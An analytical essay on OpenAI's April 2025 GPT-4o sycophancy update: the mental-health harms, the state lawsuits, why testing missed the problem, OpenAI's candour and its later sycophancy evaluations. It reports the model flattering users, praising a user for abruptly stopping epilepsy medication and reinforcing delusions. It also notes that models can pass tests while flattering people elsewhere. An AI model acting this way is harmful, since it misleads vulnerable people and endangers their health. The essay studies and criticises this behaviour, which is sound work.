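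Later reporting makes it harder to dismiss the accounts as inventions or isolated cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists look for such cases, so the count doesn't show how common they are. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

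voidspark had written that there would always be "an edge case out of hundreds of millions of users". With 800 million people using ChatGPT every week, 0.07 per cent is 560,000. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and the figure comes from a period when the default model was less agreeable than the one voidspark was defending. But a company with more than half a million users in that condition has to design for them.

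### The lawsuits

American states began making the engagement argument in court in 2026, starting with Florida on 1 June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI and Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. That month, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), 42 states demanded documents from the company as they scrutinized features including ChatGPT's engagement hooks and agreeable tone.

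Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October under their consumer protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to the newsletter Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. This is a stronger version of dpfu's charge, because "engineered" means OpenAI did it on purpose.

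No court has yet upheld these allegations, and some of the evidence offered for intent is thin. Lawyers for a user who nearly died allege in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement", and they quote the April post's line about overly supportive answers. Florida quotes the same line, according to the trade site PPC Land, which describes sycophancy as "a designed feature" in its account of the case. But OpenAI admitted in that line only that the model flattered users, not that it wanted the model to do so. The return rates that Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported would be stronger evidence for the states, although even those suggest more that OpenAI tolerated flattery than that it ordered it.

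OpenAI's public reply focuses on children. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company says it has built in protections for teenagers and reminds people to take breaks. OpenAI also says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This fairly answers the claim that the typical teenager is hooked. But an average can stay low while a small number of people talk to the chatbot for hours every day, and most of the reports of harm describe such people.

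## Should testing have stopped the update, and was OpenAI candid about it?

OpenAI had enough warning to delay the April update, because some of its testers had doubts about the model. Readers in the first thread didn't know this. They argued about whether OpenAI had tested the model at all and whether its explanation was honest.

### Offline evaluations

In frontpage's copy of the thread, theletterf asked whether OpenAI tested changes like this before releasing them, and thought a team of interaction designers and writers could do it. OpenAI did test them, and according to the May post, its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Lambert estimated that the pre-release checks included something like hundreds of signals, but sycophancy was not among them. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as models that mirror their users and users who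 rely on a model emotionally, but had not made this research part of its launch process.

remoquete proposed testing with prompts already known to cause trouble, and compared this to the Voight-Kampff test, the interview that exposes androids in the film *Blade Runner*. thethethethe doubted it would be that simple. ChatGPT's replies also depend on what it remembers about each user, on custom instructions and on small differences in wording, and a bad release might leave bad memories behind. Lambert made a similar point about memory. To test it, OpenAI would have to invent users who between them represent all normal use, which is almost impossible.

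OpenAI didn't need full test coverage, which may be impossible, to catch flattery this obvious. The commenter onlyrealcuzzo sent some slightly inaccurate technical documentation to four chatbots. Gemini criticized it harshly, and Claude and Grok had similar criticisms. ChatGPT gave it 10 out of 10 in two categories and 8.5 for accuracy, and called it "truly fantastic". This was one person's trial with one document, but OpenAI could easily have run hundreds like it with faulty documents, bad business plans and dangerous decisions.

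EvgeniyZh wanted a public leaderboard, expecting developers to work hard for the top score. They probably would, but a model trained to do well on a known list of prompts could still flatter people who ask about something else.

### Vibe checks

The people who do OpenAI's vibe checks are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well. Before the April launch, some were concerned about the model's changed tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

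Some people on HN had assumed that nobody inside the company noticed anything. nickdothutton wrote that OpenAI's employees "thought it was just fine", and that this revealed a lot about its culture. practice9 guessed, more charitably, that staff almost always used reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, and so never saw how GPT-4o had changed. whimsicalism replied that staff definitely used the advanced voice mode, which ran on a version of GPT-4o.

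The May post shows that some employees did notice. practice9 may have been partly right about employees' habits, though. Lambert writes that many people at leading labs use carefully written prompts or special model versions, and can miss what the average user sees. This could explain why the rest of the company didn't report a problem, but not why OpenAI launched the update, since the expert testers had tried the new model and expressed doubts.

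### Safety evaluations

OpenAI's safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users. It also measured hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a release. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and for risky new products. OpenAI expected the April release to be "a fairly subtle update", so the release may not have qualified for red teaming.

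A flattering model can pass tests like these because its users usually aren't trying to hurt anyone. In the first thread, thethethethe had pointed to this gap, writing that AI safety was about much more than instructions for making bombs.

Even a test for the right danger needs a standard for a good answer, and commenters disagreed on what that standard should be. firtoz asked whether ChatGPT should tell the user who had stopped taking medication to resume it, or say it wasn't qualified to have an opinion. bowsamic suggested that it refuse to give medical advice. Teever asked whether it should also refuse to help with a stubbed toe, or with a paper about how doctors decide to stop chemotherapy. make3 thought people didn't want a model that refuses to talk to them.

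jslpc, who takes medication for epilepsy, described a much easier case. If jslpc confidently announced a decision to stop taking it abruptly, ChatGPT praised the decision as courageous, although stopping would greatly increase the risk of a seizure. OpenAI could have tested for that kind of praise without settling the harder arguments about refusal. People who disagree about the best reply can still agree that congratulations are a bad one.

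### A/B tests

OpenAI's A/B tests record users' ratings, their usage, and which of two side-by-side replies they choose. The small number of users who tried the April update seemed to like it.

franze called these tests "crap" and admitted to just choosing whichever answer came faster. Careless choices don't necessarily favour either model, but they can if one is quicker. Suppose that 60 per cent of users read both replies, and that 40 per cent of these readers prefer the new model. The other users pick the faster reply. (The numbers are invented.) The new model's share of the vote is then:

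- equally fast: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 44%
- always faster: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 64%

The new model wins when it is faster, even though most people who read the replies like it less. OpenAI has not said that speed affected the April result, so this remains a possible flaw in the method.

im3w1l recalled a side-by-side choice in which one of the replies belittled and insulted the user for asking the question. It happened only once, but a preference for flattery over insults would not show that people want flattery. MaxikCZ suggested, with some sarcasm, that OpenAI could let users explain in words what they liked and then analyse the comments at scale. That would help with people like franze, though less with those who sincerely mistake flattery for a fair assessment.

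An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a hypothetical test of 10,000. A new model could make all seven worse without visibly changing the average rating, and some of them might give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI could therefore have learned from its A/B test that most users liked the update, but not that it was safe.

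### Metrics or judgement?

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because users had responded well, and in the May post it called this "the wrong call". Outside HN, Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

Deciding whether to stop the update was harder than it looks in hindsight. Lambert explains that odd models are common and that testers can talk themselves into thinking one is good or bad. Researchers are used to improving measurable scores, so relying on someone's impression "feels risky".

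People also want different things from the same model. On HN, empath75 liked the agreeable manner for planning a *Dungeons & Dragons* campaign but found it extremely annoying when preparing for a job interview. Lambert wondered whether the withdrawn version might have been a far better assistant for most purposes but useless for personal reflection and debate. If testers could block whatever they disliked, they might block improvements that other people would have welcomed.

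Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, nevertheless wanted to give the expert testers a veto. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), published outside HN, he argued that if they collectively object, OpenAI should have to persuade them before launching, or at the very least find out why the model feels wrong to them.

How strong a veto should be depends on how often testers are right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers object to 8 of these and to 18 of the 90 good ones. An absolute veto would then block 18 good updates and 8 bad ones. A short investigation of all 26 could stop most of the bad updates and only delay the good ones.

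Mowshowitz's proposal is closer to this kind of investigation than to an absolute veto, because OpenAI could still launch once it had answered the objections. The rule would have been sensible in April. OpenAI released a major GPT-4o update only every couple of months, so a week's delay would have done little harm. Testers asked to find out what was wrong would probably have tried a few bad ideas on the model and noticed that it praised the ideas.

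### Was OpenAI candid?

Some commenters gave OpenAI credit for the April post. keyle thought it was good that the company had publicly got ahead of the problem. SeanAnderson was very happy about the rollback and the "(light) post mortem", but wished OpenAI had acted much sooner, since the behaviour was obviously bad.

bigyabai was less impressed and dismissed the promise about long-term user satisfaction as "marketing speak". Companies credit their users whenever they change something, bigyabai argued, and undoing one release doesn't prove that they are dedicated to them. flakiness's complaint that the post contained no detail about training was also justified.

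rvz went much further and called the affair "a complete stunt to prop up attention". mrcwinn replied that OpenAI's user growth was already explosive and hardly needed such a scheme, and TZubiri asked why the company would damage its reputation and risk liability for attention. They were right to reject the theory. OpenAI went on to publish a detailed account of its own bad decision, and Florida has since quoted the April post against it in court.

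bigyabai's scepticism holds up better. In April, OpenAI promised more evaluations without disclosing that it had no launch test for sycophancy or that some of its testers had been uneasy. It admitted both three days later, and several critics outside HN warmed to it. Willison, who had called the April post "relatively thin", was one of them. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that the company had "said it plainly". Lambert expected people to cite the May post as one of the best accounts of how leading labs decide what to release.

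Mowshowitz also thanked OpenAI, but was stunned that testers' warnings had not already been grounds for blocking a launch. He wanted a test for every goal in the Model Spec and a wider search for faults that nobody had thought to measure. He also noticed that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal. The sycophancy test OpenAI promised would catch a repeat of the April failure but might well miss a different one.

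Mowshowitz quotes another critic, John Pressman, who thought outsiders still couldn't tell whether this was a minor deployment error or a "five alarm fire". Mowshowitz answered that OpenAI had revealed enough about the launch decision to show that its process was close to a five alarm fire. He agreed that much less was known about how the model had become sycophantic. That distinction is reasonable, since OpenAI reported no separate tests of the training changes.

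Later reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries makes the May post look less complete. They describe a warning from the Model Behavior team that came much closer to naming sycophancy than "slightly off" suggests. OpenAI also listed "usage patterns" among the things it checks in A/B tests, but didn't mention the update's good return rate. It assured users that the restored version gave "more balanced responses", although that version was one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic.

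OpenAI was candid about having made a bad decision, but it played down how clear the warning had been and left out a result that gave it a commercial reason to launch.

### What became of the promises?

OpenAI did add tests for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, listed "minimizing sycophancy" among the model's advances. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025) quotes the results. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke a bad reply, much as remoquete had proposed. On this test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75 per cent less often with paying users.

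The A/B results are particularly encouraging because OpenAI had admitted in May that its A/B tests lacked the right signals for this problem. But they show only relative change, so a 69 per cent fall could mean a drop from 10 per cent of replies to about 3, or from 1 per cent to about 0.3. Mowshowitz welcomed the change as a large short-term improvement, even if it partly meant making the flattery subtler. He did not expect training against one kind of bad behaviour to work in the long term.

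OpenAI took longer to test for emotional reliance, which it had said in May was not yet part of its launch checks. It announced tests for this in October 2025, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. More than 170 mental health experts had helped the company improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and OpenAI reported that this work had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent.

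The addendum is also some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to tell people about updates. It compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, so OpenAI documented a change even though the model's name stayed the same. But OpenAI published the comparison after launching the update, and a major safety project is not the kind of subtle change it had promised to announce.

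Several people in the first thread had wanted that kind of notice. RainyDayTmrw worried that OpenAI could replace the model behind the name "4o" and break something that depended on it. cadamsdotcom wanted ChatGPT to be more like a hammer, which behaves the same way every time. intellectronica thought this was too much to ask of a chatbot and that only API customers should be able to depend on fixed versions. That policy is defensible, but people who can't choose their version have a greater need to know when it changes.

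OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour is the hardest for outsiders to check, because they don't normally see the models it withholds. The company does seem to have set a standard for sycophancy. When users complained that GPT-5 was colder, OpenAI promised to make it warmer and introduced four optional personalities. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind-test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's assurance that all four "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy". This suggests that a personality could fall short, but not that OpenAI would necessarily withhold one that did.

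OpenAI has released many models since GPT-5, so the 2025 scores are no guide to how its current ones behave. It has also become more explicit about the limits of its tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a caution to the alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This also applies to sycophancy tests, since a model may behave well on the test prompts and flatter people elsewhere.

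Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, has measured sycophancy in real requests for advice. According to MetaSignal Daily's *Daily AI News* (2026), it analysed a million conversations and found that about 6 per cent involved personal guidance, for example about a job or a conflict. An automatic classifier then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Willison quotes the results from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*:

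| Type of conversation | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |

Nine per cent of 6 per cent is about 0.5 per cent of all conversations, so an overall average would make the problem look tiny. But Claude was sycophantic in more than a third of conversations about spirituality. Spirituality was also the subject of the first thread's argument over a user who had stopped taking medication and believed they were hearing God.

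These percentages can't be compared directly with GPT-5's score of 0.052, because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that could provoke bad replies, while Anthropic examined what people had actually asked. But they show why a single score is not enough, since a model with a low average can still flatter people most often when they talk about their relationships or faith.
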